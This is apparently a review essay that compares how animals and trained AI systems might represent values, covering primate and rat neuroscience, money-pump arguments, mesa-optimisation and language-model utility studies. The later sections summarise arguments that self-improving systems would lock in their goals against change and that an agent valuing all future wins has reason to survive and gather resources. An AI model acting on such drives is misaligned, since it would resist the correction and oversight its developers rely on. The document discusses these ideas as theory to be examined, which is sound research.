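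The monkeys took more risks as inspections became more expensive, though not exactly as often as predicted. Neurons that encoded the monkey's tendency to look at the risky target should then have fired more, but the average firing of 52 neurons before movements to that target did not change significantly. This is some of the best evidence that an animal has a value signal and not just a policy.

This interpretation depends on game theory being right that the two options were equally valuable to the monkeys. Measured in water, they were not quite equal, and the difference varied between blocks. The neurons' firing might also have stayed the same because they were insensitive to value in this game. Dorris and Glimcher checked this by estimating how the value of the risky option fluctuated from trial to trial. Of 48 neurons, 23 fired more in at least one of the six parts of a trial when the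 estimate was higher, and 6 fired less. If the six parts were independent, chance would produce about seven neurons of each kind, so the 23 are hard to attribute to chance.

Dorris and Glimcher also doubled all the rewards, and the firing of 22 neurons did not change significantly. They concluded that these neurons encode the value of a movement as a share of the total value of the available movements. A monkey could use these shares to choose where to look, but not to decide whether to keep playing, because the shares stay the same if every reward loses value in the same proportion.

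### Comparing different goods

A common scale should also cover rewards of different kinds. Spurrett cites 2008 work by Klein, Deaner and Platt, who found that neurons involved in eye movements reflected the value of social rewards as well as drinks. Much of the other evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain just above the eyes.

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported on monkeys choosing between different amounts of different juices. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, a neuron that encodes the value of what the monkey chooses should fire equally for either, although the taste and volume differ. According to the summary of this line of research in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, some cells encoded the value of one of the juices on offer, others encoded which juice the monkey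 chose, and a third group encoded the value of the chosen juice, whichever juice that was. A circuit for comparing values would need these quantities as inputs and outputs.

A signal could still track value without influencing choice. According to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, electrical stimulation experiments have causally linked the values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex to what animals choose. However, experiments that damage or silence the area have had mixed results, including the negative result reported in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the area for simple choices between options whose value they have experienced directly. They favour the view that it represents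 the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict values, among other things.

The rats that chose between sugar and brain stimulation provide another kind of causal evidence, because the experimenters put one of the rewards straight into the brain. Shizgal and Conover used these choices to work out where the two rewards become comparable. When they gave rats a drug that depleted their sodium, the rats gave up moderately strong stimulation to get salt water, but the drug hardly changed how hard they would work for stimulation alone. In another test, they closed the tube that drained the stomach, so that a rat could fill up on sugar. Over half an hour, one rat lost its preference for sugar plus stimulation over the same stimulation alone, and two others came to prefer the stimulation alone. Again, the value of the stimulation hardly changed.

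So bodily needs seem to adjust the value of a taste before the brain combines it with the value of the stimulation. If a shortage of salt acted on a single measure of value instead, it would make sugar more attractive too. Shizgal and Conover also think a single measure explains why such crude stimulation has value to a rat. A current through a thick wire would scramble a signal that had to specify a taste or a smell. But if the signal carried only an amount, more pulses could mean more value.

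This is good evidence that rats evaluate different outcomes on a common scale. It is less clear that they represent the expected value of touching each spout, because the stimulation arrives after the choice, and a learner that stored only a policy would also need to evaluate its rewards on a common scale.

Human brain imaging has found similar patterns. Spurrett reports that a 2012 review by Levy and Glimcher covered many studies in which activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, rose with the value of money, including uncertain and delayed payments. Other studies in the review found consistent correlations for consumer goods, food and drink, pain and social reputation. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which questions whether there is a common currency of value, describes an experiment where activity in one region tracked the rate at which people would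 exchange money for the sight of attractive faces. But a scanner measures blood flow in regions that contain many neurons, so different neurons might respond to the money and the faces.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting reward. A monkey's dopamine neurons fire in a burst when it gets juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey has learned that a light predicts the juice, the burst follows the light instead. If the juice then fails to arrive, the neurons' firing drops below its normal rate when the juice was due. The prediction error in Q-learning behaves the same way.

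An error signal like this requires a prediction to compare the reward with, and Spurrett counts predictions of reward as one form of preference. But if the brain learns like an actor–critic, it may use these predictions only for learning, and choose actions with a separate policy.

### The case against economic values in the brain

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain does not usually choose by computing values, although it may be able to when necessary. By "value" they mean an item's worth on a single numerical scale for all kinds of goods, regardless of what else is available. They say we don't need to work out how much a car or an orange is worth to tell that the car is better for getting across town.

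Hayden and Niv point out that anything that influences choice will be correlated with value, because experimenters infer value from choices. Valuable things attract attention and prompt more vigorous movements, for example. A neuron that encodes only which juice is on offer might also appear to encode value. Suppose each neuron responds to three juices in a random order of strength. Of the six possible orders, one rises with value and one falls with it, so a third of these neurons would look as if they encoded value. With four juices, it would be one in twelve. Hayden and Niv note that some orbitofrontal neurons fire more for better options and others fire less, but most show no relationship with value.

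However, *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* cites recordings that are hard to explain by the juice's identity alone. Orbitofrontal neurons that respond to an odour associated with a juice respond less after the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The odour still predicts the same juice, but the juice is now worth less to the animal. But attention could also explain this result, because a full animal may take less notice of the odour.

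A more serious problem is that neurons' responses to an option can depend on the alternative. In a 1999 study by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv argue that such a signal already reflects a comparison between the options, so it can't be the input to that comparison. Other studies found that values were more stable across contexts, but Hayden and Niv think most of the evidence favours a relative signal.

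They propose that the brain learns policies directly. In an experiment they cite, by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two other options lost less often. When people later had to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to choose the losing one. An agent that had stored each option's expected value would not do this, but one that had learned which option to favour in each pair might, because it had learned to favour the losing option over the other option in its pair.

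These findings are stronger evidence against fixed values than against preferences as Spurrett defines them. Preferences in his sense can be relative, patchy and inconsistent, so Tremblay and Schultz's neurons might encode preferences even if they don't encode economic value. Palminteri's result could also be explained by an agent measuring value against the average for its context. A purely policy-based account has trouble explaining the inspection game, where the monkeys' choices changed a great deal but the average firing did not. But Spurrett also claims that agents use preferences to compare food, water and safety in a single abstract quantity, which requires something like the common scale that Hayden and Niv doubt.

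They suggest testing for such a scale by checking whether values add up. If a neuron encodes value, its response to a new combination of two offers of 0.1 ml of juice should match its response to a single offer of 0.2 ml. They knew of no one who had run this test. Using two different rewards would be a stricter test, because portions of the same juice add up in volume as well as in value. Shizgal and Conover's rats passed a behavioural test of this kind when they treated sugar and stimulation together as better than sugar alone.

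Hayden and Niv also compare the brain to a swarm of bees choosing a nest site. Sites differ in about twenty ways that matter, such as size, sunlight and safety from predators. Each scout checks only three or four of these, and not very accurately. It then returns and signals how good the site seemed, which attracts other bees to the site. Scouts compete for followers until one site wins, so the swarm can choose well even though no bee has calculated the full value of any site. But a scout's signal stands for how good a site is and influences the choice, so it counts as an explicit representation of value on the definition used here. The bees lack only a central place that compares the values.

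### Slugs, worms and insects

Some animals with simple bodies and few neurons make surprisingly orderly choices, though we might expect them to have fewer preferences if preferences are useful mainly to animals with many possible actions.

In 2000 Rhanor Gillette and colleagues reported that a predatory sea slug combines hunger, taste and pain when it decides whether to feed. A hungry slug will bite at things that make a well-fed one turn away. A fixed order of priorities, with pain always above hunger or always below it, could not produce this behaviour. (The hormone that stops slugs from eating their own eggs is much closer to a fixed order.) One simple explanation is that hunger lowers the threshold for biting. Excitation in the feeding circuit would then rise with the food's value to the slug, fall with the danger, and determine what the slug did. That might count as a preference in Spurrett's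 sense, even if it covered only one decision.

Katzen and colleagues (2023) studied the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. They offered worms different mixtures of bacteria to eat and checked whether their choices were consistent, using a test that economists apply to shoppers. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, their other purchases should not show that they prefer the second. The worms' choices were consistent enough to be described as maximising a utility function. Their preferences also depended on what they had eaten before, and learning them required dopamine.

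This seems to conflict with Spurrett's suggestion that nematodes use dopamine for movement but apparently cannot learn from reward, although learning to prefer a food differs from learning which action brings it. A worm could also make consistent choices without a separate stage for comparing values, if each kind of food affected how long the worm kept feeding. Worms have few enough neurons that researchers might eventually trace the whole process and find out whether such a stage exists.

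Spurrett relies on a different test for most other animals. He takes the ability to learn from reward to show that an animal has preferences, and he cites a 2013 review that found this ability in bees, flies, cockroaches, ants, crabs, crayfish, lobsters and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses. (The cockroach is Sterelny's example of an animal that runs from a gust of air, but it evidently does other things more flexibly.) But an animal can also learn from reward by adjusting a policy, so the list may include some that never represent the expected value of an action.

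### Why real values are imperfect

Even animals that represent values rarely choose as consistently as an ideal agent would. Spurrett expects this because he thinks preferences have to share the limitations of the brains that contain them.

Neurons have a maximum firing rate, so they cannot use a separate rate for every possible amount. Sensory systems therefore encode differences from a baseline that shifts with recent conditions. Cells in the retina, for example, respond to light relative to its recent average intensity. If the brain computes values from signals like these, or compresses the values themselves in the same way, the signal for an option will depend on its context.

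Suppose the brain encodes each option's value as a share of the total, as Dorris and Glimcher suggest. Two options worth 8 and 6 then produce signals of about 0.57 and 0.43, a gap of 0.14. If we add three options worth 2 each, the first two signals fall to 0.40 and 0.30, and the gap shrinks to 0.10. With the same noise in the signals, the animal will now choose the 6 over the 8 more often, even though it never wants the poor options.

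The same kind of coding might explain why many animals are inconsistent about delayed rewards. If the brain compresses long delays, an extra two minutes will seem like a lot when the alternative is immediate and very little when both rewards are far away. A common formula for this is

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where $A$ is the size of the reward, $D$ is the delay, and $k$ determines how quickly value falls. Let $k$ be 1 per minute. An immediate reward of 4 is worth 4, while a reward of 6 in two minutes is worth 2, so the animal takes the smaller one. If we add ten minutes to both delays, the smaller reward is worth about 0.36 and the larger one 0.46. The animal now prefers the larger reward, but will change its mind as the time approaches. An animal whose values fell by a fixed percentage each minute would never reverse its preference like this. Spurrett presents compressed coding as a plausible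 explanation for these reversals, and there may be others.

Animals may also save effort by grouping their options. Suppose an animal has five modes, such as foraging and resting, with ten actions in each. Comparing every action would take fifty evaluations, but choosing a mode first and then comparing the actions within it would take fifteen. This shortcut fails when the best action belongs to a mode that looks poor overall. Some actions may not be evaluated at all. Spurrett gives the example of what a newborn must do to get its first food, since an infant that experimented with alternatives might starve.

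Finally, evaluation seems to happen in many parts of the brain at once, as Cisek's account of competing actions predicts. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, the dorsomedial striatum and the mediodorsal thalamus, and reports that interfering with any of them can change an animal's choices. This might explain why damage to the orbitofrontal cortex has such mixed effects, because other regions could take over some of its functions. Having several such regions also makes the theory harder to refute, because if an animal still chooses well after losing one region that encodes value, a defender of preferences can always suggest that it is using another.

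### Are the errors really errors?

In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) offer another explanation for inconsistent choices. They argue that animals evolved in environments where conditions vary over time and space, and good or bad conditions tend to persist. A decision rule that works well in such environments can look irrational in a laboratory where each trial is independent of the last.

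For example, suppose an animal must survive for 30 days before it can breed. Safe and dangerous seasons are equally likely, and it cannot tell which kind it is in. If it forages boldly, its chance of surviving each day is 99% in a safe season and 80% in a dangerous one. If it is cautious, and so eats less, the chances are 97% and 90%. Over a single day, caution is better, with an average survival of 93.5% against 89.5%. But over 30 days, the bold animal survives 37% of the time and the cautious one only 22%. Neither is likely to survive a dangerous season, so the animal should behave as though the season were safe, even though an experimenter who tested it for a day would conclude that it was too optimistic.

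A similar argument applies to choices that change when a third option appears. If a dangerous place with plenty of food will still be there tomorrow, an animal can settle for a safer place with less food today, because it can go to the dangerous one if it gets desperate. Without that fallback, it may have to take more risks among the remaining options. Its preference between two options can therefore depend on a third that it hardly ever chooses, even if nothing is wrong with how it represents their values.

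Fawcett and colleagues make no assumptions about what happens inside the animal, so their explanation is compatible with both explicit values and simpler rules. It also doesn't rule out limits on neural coding, and a single bias might have both causes. But the two explanations suggest different patterns across species. If a bias is an adaptation to changing conditions, it should be strongest in animals that eat patchy, short-lived food, such as fruit or nectar, and weaker in grazing animals. If it comes from a limit that all neurons share, it should be more widespread.

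One well-studied bias is the tendency to react badly to a drop in quality. Honeybees trained on a 50% sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20% solution than bees that have only ever had the weaker one. Fawcett and colleagues report that researchers have found these contrast effects in honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. Ecology might explain the difference, or species might have inherited the bias, or its absence, along with other features of their nervous systems.

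### Do complex lives go with represented values?

None of these experiments tests whether animals with larger repertoires or more complex environments are more likely to represent values. The contrast effects come closest to a comparison across species, but they show a bias in behaviour, not whether an animal has an internal value. It is also hard to see why a starling would have a much larger repertoire than a pigeon.

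The neural evidence doesn't settle the question either. Monkeys, rats and humans all have large repertoires of actions, so finding value signals in them fits the prediction, but to test it we would need to know whether the signals are missing or less extensive in animals with simpler lives. Worms and slugs seem to have far fewer possible actions, yet they too trade off advantages and disadvantages. Perhaps they do this with simple circuits that cover one kind of choice, while animals with larger repertoires compare many kinds. That would fit Spurrett's argument well, but no one can establish it from behaviour alone.

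A proper test would measure internal value in the same way across many species, and measure their repertoires and environments separately. It would also have to allow for common ancestry, since closely related species may share a mechanism even if they now live differently. Fawcett and colleagues suggest studying biases more directly by letting fruit flies or nematodes evolve in the laboratory under different patterns of environmental change. Researchers could use the same method to test whether more variable conditions favour represented values, provided they examined the animals' neurons as well as their choices.

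## Does the argument justify modelling artificial agents as utility maximisers?

Researchers often model advanced AI systems as expected utility maximisers to predict how they will behave. This could mean that a utility function describes what a system does, or that the system contains a representation of utilities and uses it to choose. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) separates these two claims and examines only the first, because predicting a system's behaviour doesn't require knowing what is inside it.

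Spurrett's argument is relevant to the second claim. He uses robots and learning programs as examples, but his conclusion is about animals, so extending it to machines requires a further argument.

### A money pump

The first claim is usually supported by coherence arguments, according to which an agent will waste things it values unless it chooses as if it were maximising some utility function. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a carrot, and a carrot to an apple. It starts with a carrot. It pays a trader 1p to swap the carrot for a banana, 1p to swap the banana for an apple, and 1p to swap the apple for a carrot. The agent has its carrot back but is 3p poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which is known as a money pump.

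*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the trick fails against an agent that knows all three offers in advance. Such an agent can work out that it would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave it with a carrot. It prefers a banana to a carrot, so it willingly pays 1p for the first swap and then stops.

But a different set of offers catches this agent too. It now starts with an apple, and it again knows what is coming:

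1. It can pay 1p to keep the apple and end the trading.
2. If it refuses, it can swap the apple for a banana, which also ends the trading.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap the apple for a carrot.

The agent would take the carrot at the third offer, so the second offer is really a choice between a banana and a carrot, and it would take the banana. If it refuses the first offer, then, it will end up with a banana, and it would rather have an apple and be a penny poorer. So it pays the penny, although it could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing every offer, as an agent that preferred apples to carrots would have done.

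An agent can also waste resources without anyone exploiting it. *Coherence arguments lead to utility theory* describes a hospital manager with a budget of $1,000,000 who wants to save as many lives as possible. If she does this perfectly, an observer can infer a consistent price she puts on a life. If she instead spends $500,000 on a treatment that saves one life and turns down another that would save two for the same money, she could save an extra life by switching. This is the reasoning behind the shadow price of an animal's time, and it depends on the manager having a single measure of success.

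Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019) argues that using expected utility to reason about advanced AI is more than academic habit or mathematical convenience. Bales sets out a simple version of the argument, while noting that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced. In this version, an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory can be led into a guaranteed loss. AI systems as capable as humans will not be exploitable in this way, so they will act as if they maximised expected utility.

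### Do the theorems support the argument?

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, objects that no theorem establishes the first step. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage show which preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility, but they are not about exploitation. Dutch book arguments show that faults in an agent's probabilities, not its preferences, can lead it into a sure loss. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than some alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

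Money pump arguments therefore rest on assumptions about how agents behave, and Thornley thinks one of them is probably false. It concerns completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to either option would make it prefer that option, as it would with two pots of ten dollars. But the extra dollar might make no difference, in which case the agent has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

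A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering an agent that has the egg a swap for the album, then a swap for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but if it accepts both, it loses a dollar. Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg, it will refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album.

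He shows that this policy makes an agent immune to every money pump against incomplete preferences. The policy also never requires the agent to act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. The most careful money-pump arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to such an agent either.

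Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when preferences are just dispositions to choose. He thinks the problem lies in continuity, the axiom that an agent will accept a small enough risk of something bad for the sake of something better. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid any chance of disaster, even one in a billion. This may be foolish, but the agent gets the lower risk it wants in return, so it isn't guaranteed to lose. Similarly, an animal that stays in its burrow rather than accept any risk from predators may starve, but it keeps the safety it values most.

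Bales points out that a theorist could drop continuity and still have a formal model of an agent, but the model would rule out fewer behaviours. He thinks it may be better to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption and admit that arguments from exploitation do not justify it.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Even if the argument worked, its conclusion might be empty. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out an objection that Rohin Shah raised in 2018. A creature that just twitches on the ground maximises its expected utility perfectly if we give it a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does in each situation, given the whole history of the world so far, and 0 to everything else. Yet nobody would call this creature goal-directed or fear that it might take over the world.

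The same device lets us describe the victim of a money pump as a utility maximiser. Bales explains that such an agent's utilities might depend on time. Suppose it assigns a utility of 1 to having a banana after the first trade, 1 to an apple after the second and 1 to a carrot after the third, and cares very little about pennies. It then gets nearly 3 units of utility by trading in a circle, and would get none by refusing to trade.

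The choices in Allais's example were inconsistent with maximising expected utility only because utility was assumed to depend on money alone. If utility can depend on anything, including the agent's own actions, then any behaviour maximises some utility function. So calling an AI system a utility maximiser is informative about its behaviour only if we also specify what its utilities can depend on.

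Bales suggests two ways to find suitable limits. Researchers could study current training methods, assuming that future systems will resemble today's, or they could argue that capable systems will tend to have fairly simple utility functions. The limits make a large difference. A system that assigns a utility of 1 to every chess game it wins, whenever and wherever it plays, has a reason to survive and gather resources so that it can keep winning. It has much less reason to do either if it assigns that utility only to winning the present game. But Bales observes that we would then be learning more from knowing the system's goals than from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

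### Grace's reply

Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that it can make some kinds of behaviour more likely. A utility function may fit an agent's behaviour even though the agent's actual preferences conflict, and that conflict gives someone a reason to change the agent.

She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the morning classes, and is worse off than at the start. If the program has internal preferences for saving the user's money and for getting a better membership, but weights them differently in different comparisons, it has wasted $1 a week by its own standards. An observer who can't see those preferences could suppose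 that it simply likes agreeing to things.

Pressure to correct this could come from the program itself, which might notice the conflict and revise its preferences. Its makers, or a process that selects for success, might also change it, or programs that don't waste money might replace it. Grace expects the revised agent to resemble the original. If an agent sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing an elaborate sequence of trades. It will then waste less and pursue much the same things more effectively. She therefore thinks that pressure towards coherence is also, on the whole, pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

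This is a good answer to the charge that coherence makes no difference to what we should expect. But it does not show that AI systems will have utility functions, because it starts from agents that already have internal preferences. Grace acknowledges that if a creature has only tendencies to behave in certain ways, coherence arguments "don't obviously even apply to it". The makers of such a system could still have a reason to change it, because its behaviour wastes things *they* value, but they could correct its policy without giving it any values. An argument like Spurrett's, if it extends to machines, would have to explain where the internal preferences come from.

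### How much would an agent gain from coherence?

Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. She notes that humans still make the inconsistent choices in Allais's example after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Bales gives several reasons to think that the benefits of full coherence are small.

Companies compete hard for money, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board will then vote for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, even if each member's preferences are transitive. Companies keep using majority voting, presumably because rivals rarely exploit these cycles or because voting has other advantages.

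To exploit an agent's incoherence, someone has to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to offer. Even a perfectly coherent agent is still open to most ordinary kinds of exploitation. A fraudster can lie to it, and an investor who understands the stock market better can profit at its expense. A system's makers might do more good by improving its knowledge of the stock market than by making it coherent.

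Exact calculation can also be infeasible. If an agent distinguishes 30 yes-or-no facts about the world, it has more than a billion possible states to consider. It can treat many states as the same, but then it will miss some of the differences between them. Bales also considers an AI that has cyclic preferences and designs its own successor. If the AI prefers C to A, but gives its successor the opposite preference to remove the cycle, the successor will pay to give up C for A, which is worse by the first AI's preferences.

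Bales concludes that advanced systems will probably be pushed towards behaving like expected utility maximisers, mainly in situations that they often meet or where others are likely to exploit them. This is close to Spurrett's picture of animals, whose preferences can be patchy and need only help the animal more than they burden it. But Bales is describing behaviour, and a good policy could also produce behaviour that is coherent only in some situations.

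### Why a self-improving system might make its utilities explicit

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that self-improving AI systems will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as economic utility functions. He explains why in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of his lecture on the paper.

He starts with a chess program whose goals are buried in a complicated algorithm. If the program can rewrite its own software, a faster algorithm will help it in every later game. But a rewrite that accidentally changed its goals would make everything it did afterwards worse by its present goals. It therefore has a reason to work out what its goals are and record them clearly before it allows any rewriting. Future versions will also need the record because they will make further changes.

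A program with more than one goal needs a way to weigh its goals as well as a list of them. Suppose a program is meant to play both chess and draughts, and an upgrade would make it win five more games of chess a year but lose ten more games of draughts. If a win at chess is worth 3 and a win at draughts is worth 1, the upgrade brings a net gain of 5. If each is worth 1, it brings a net loss of 5. The program cannot decide whether to install the upgrade without these weights, which a utility function contains.

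In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argues that self-improvement leads systems to allocate their physical and computing resources by a universal principle. For a system that maximises expected utility, this would be the rule of equal marginal returns, applied to memory and computing time instead of to the hours in an animal's day.

Omohundro argues that natural selection tends to remove irrational behaviour that competing species can exploit, much as competitors in a market punish irrational traders. But he thinks evolution and markets act only on weaknesses that someone is currently exploiting, whereas a system that examined its own design could consider every possible weakness in advance and remove those that didn't take too many resources to fix. He also allows for an exception that fits the reasoning about resource use in animals: if a utility function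 took up a lot of storage, a system might delete parts it did not expect to use.

Omohundro's argument assumes much more than the evolutionary one. The system must already have goals, predict how changes to its software would affect them, and be able to make those changes. Natural selection needs no foresight, because it only retains designs that happen to work. Omohundro gives a reason why a capable system might make its implicit goals explicit, but he doesn't explain why the first versions would represent values at all. Bales is unsure whether advanced systems would modify themselves in this way.

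The step from clear goals to a utility function also depends on the coherence argument. Thornley objects that Omohundro's 2007 derivation overlooks completeness and continuity. A program with a preferential gap between chess and draughts could represent its goals clearly and still have no single exchange rate between the two games.

A stored utility function also differs from a representation of an action's expected utility. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* discusses a future AI whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs, and sets aside reinforcement learners whose only goal is to maximise expected reward. To choose an action, this AI would also have to predict the states that each action might lead to. If it then added up the utilities of those states, weighted by their probabilities, it would meet Spurrett's definition of an agent with preferences. So would a reinforcement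 learner with stored action values, even without a utility function over states of the world.

### When might training produce a system that searches?

Most AI systems get their abilities from training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a neural network to improve its score. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues ask when this process would produce a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone does not make something an optimiser in this sense. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but does not search for ways to do so.

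They explicitly compare training with natural selection. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but humans pursue their own goals and search for ways to achieve them. The network's internal objective might differ from the score its designers used to train it, just as an animal's utility function can differ from its fitness.

One of their arguments is about how training should divide its effort. Suppose training can spend a total effort of $P$ on a network that has to deal with $N$ tasks, each needing a completely different policy. It can spend $x$ on making the network better at searching, which improves its performance on every task by $f(x)$. It has to divide the remaining effort among the tasks, tuning a separate response to each. The improvement on each task is then

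$$f(x) + \frac{P - x}{N}$$

If search has diminishing returns, training works best when it puts effort into search until one more unit would add only $1/N$ to each task, which is the average gain per task from putting that unit into tuning instead.

For example, let $P$ be 100 and $f(x)$ be $2\sqrt{x}$. With one task, the best investment in search is 1 unit, which gives a total improvement of 101, compared with 100 from tuning alone. With five tasks, the best investment is 25 units. Each task then improves by 25 (10 from search and 15 from tuning), compared with 20 from tuning alone. With ten tasks, the best investment is all 100 units, and each task improves by 20, compared with 10 from tuning alone.

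Hubinger and colleagues also expect training to favour search when it favours compact networks, because a short procedure for finding good actions can replace a long list of them. Schulz gave a similar reason for expecting animals to have desires. But search takes time, so a designer who penalises slow networks would make training less likely to produce it. A network that searches well might score highly, but training might still never find it if no series of small adjustments leads to it.

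### How similar are training and evolution?

The conditions for internal values in animals and for internal search in networks have a good deal in common.

| Condition | Animals | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | The best action varies in ways that simple cues do not settle | The tasks are too varied for a separate response to each |
| Many options | One body can do many things | The network can produce many outputs or plans |
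| Limited capacity | Cells, energy and time are scarce | The network has a limited size, or training favours simple solutions |
| A reachable design | A series of viable modifications leads to it | A series of small adjustments leads to it |

The comparison supports the general idea that variety makes it harder to rely on stored responses. But a network, like an animal, might deal with variety without using values. It could learn a rule such as "go towards the nearest exit" that works in every maze it meets.

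Omohundro connects his argument with natural selection, as do Hubinger and colleagues, and Grace includes selection among her sources of pressure towards coherence. Spurrett and Sterelny are trying to explain animals, while Robson, Samuelson and Swinkels use economic models of evolved agents to try to explain animals and people. None of them offers evidence about what training will do to a neural network.

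In animals, natural selection acts on survival and reproduction, and anything like a reward inside the animal has to evolve. Designers of artificial agents can supply the reward directly. They can also score every action, so that the network does not have to discover which actions lead to distant benefits, or build in a component that estimates value, as in an actor–critic system. If a network contains values because its designer built in such a component, that is not evidence that training favours them.

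Animals and artificial agents also differ in what they save by losing parts they don't need. An animal that loses a useless group of neurons can use the energy it saves for something else. An ordinary artificial neural network has a fixed number of connections and does roughly the same amount of work for every input, so losing useless connections usually saves nothing unless its designers reward smaller or faster networks. Capacity can still matter, because connections that store responses to one task are not available for another. But the network has no general upkeep that a more compact design would reduce.

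The third difference is that a program has no muscles that competing actions must share, and it may be able to run many copies of itself and pursue several plans at once. This weakens the analogy less than it might seem to, because a program with a limited budget of computing time or money must still decide how to divide it, just as the Swiss Army animal still had to choose between the pond and the pasture. A robot with one arm faces much the same conflicts as an animal with one mouth.

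### Chess networks trained on values or on moves

Trained networks are especially useful as evidence because researchers can build versions that differ only in what they learned to predict. Anian Ruoss and colleagues did this with chess in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They used Stockfish 16, a powerful chess program, to evaluate positions and moves from 10 million games. Then they trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on three different targets.

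| What the network predicts | How it chooses a move |
|---|---|
| Action values: the chance of winning after each legal move | It takes the move with the highest value |
| State values: the chance of winning from a position | It evaluates the position after each legal move and takes the best |
| Moves: what Stockfish would play | It takes the move it considers most likely |

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, predicted action values. It reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast online games, without looking ahead through sequences of moves when it played. Among the smaller networks compared, those that predicted action values played better than those that predicted state values or moves.

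However, the same games provided about 15.3 billion examples of action values from only about 530 million positions, because each position has many legal moves. When Ruoss and colleagues trained all three kinds of network on the same number of examples, most of the advantage of action values disappeared. So action values helped largely because they provided more training examples per game. The networks that learned moves directly did not need to output a value for any move.

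The experiment shows that a network can represent action values and use them to play chess very well. It is not evidence that training favours networks that do this, because the researchers chose what the networks should predict. It also doesn't rule out that the networks trained to predict moves represent values internally, since they might estimate how good each move is in order to predict which one Stockfish would choose.

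### Do language models have utilities?

No one trains a language model to output a utility for every state of the world. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether such models have coherent preferences anyway. They took 500 outcomes, described in short sentences, and asked models which outcome they preferred in many different pairs. They then looked for utilities that would predict the answers.

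Mazeika and colleagues' statistical model gives each outcome an average utility and some random variation. If two outcomes have nearly the same average, a language model should choose each about half the time, and if one average is much higher, it should nearly always choose that outcome. Larger language models fitted this pattern better than smaller ones. They also had fewer cycles in their preferences, and in the largest models less than 1% of the tested triples formed a cycle. The utilities that larger models assigned to lotteries came closer to the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities.

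These results concern fitted utility. They are not trivial in the way Shah's objection describes, because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance and required each outcome to have one utility across many comparisons. A model that answered at random, or that always chose the first option, would have fitted badly. But we can't tell from the results what produced the answers. A language model is trained on a great deal of human writing in which people compare outcomes, and it might reproduce an orderly pattern of opinions without those opinions guiding what it does.

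Mazeika and colleagues therefore did two further tests. In the first, a simple calculation from the model's internal activity could predict an outcome's fitted utility, and did so better in larger models. In the second, they asked open questions with no fixed pair of options, and the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The first test suggests that something inside the model varies with utility but, as with neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, does not show that it affects the choice. The calculation could also be picking up the tone of the description, because people may use cheerful words to describe outcomes they generally like.

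Other researchers question whether such preferences are stable enough to measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that language models' answers to surveys of cultural values changed considerably with the format of the questions, and that a model's answers on some topics did not reliably predict its answers on others. Their criticism applies most clearly to claims about what a particular model values.

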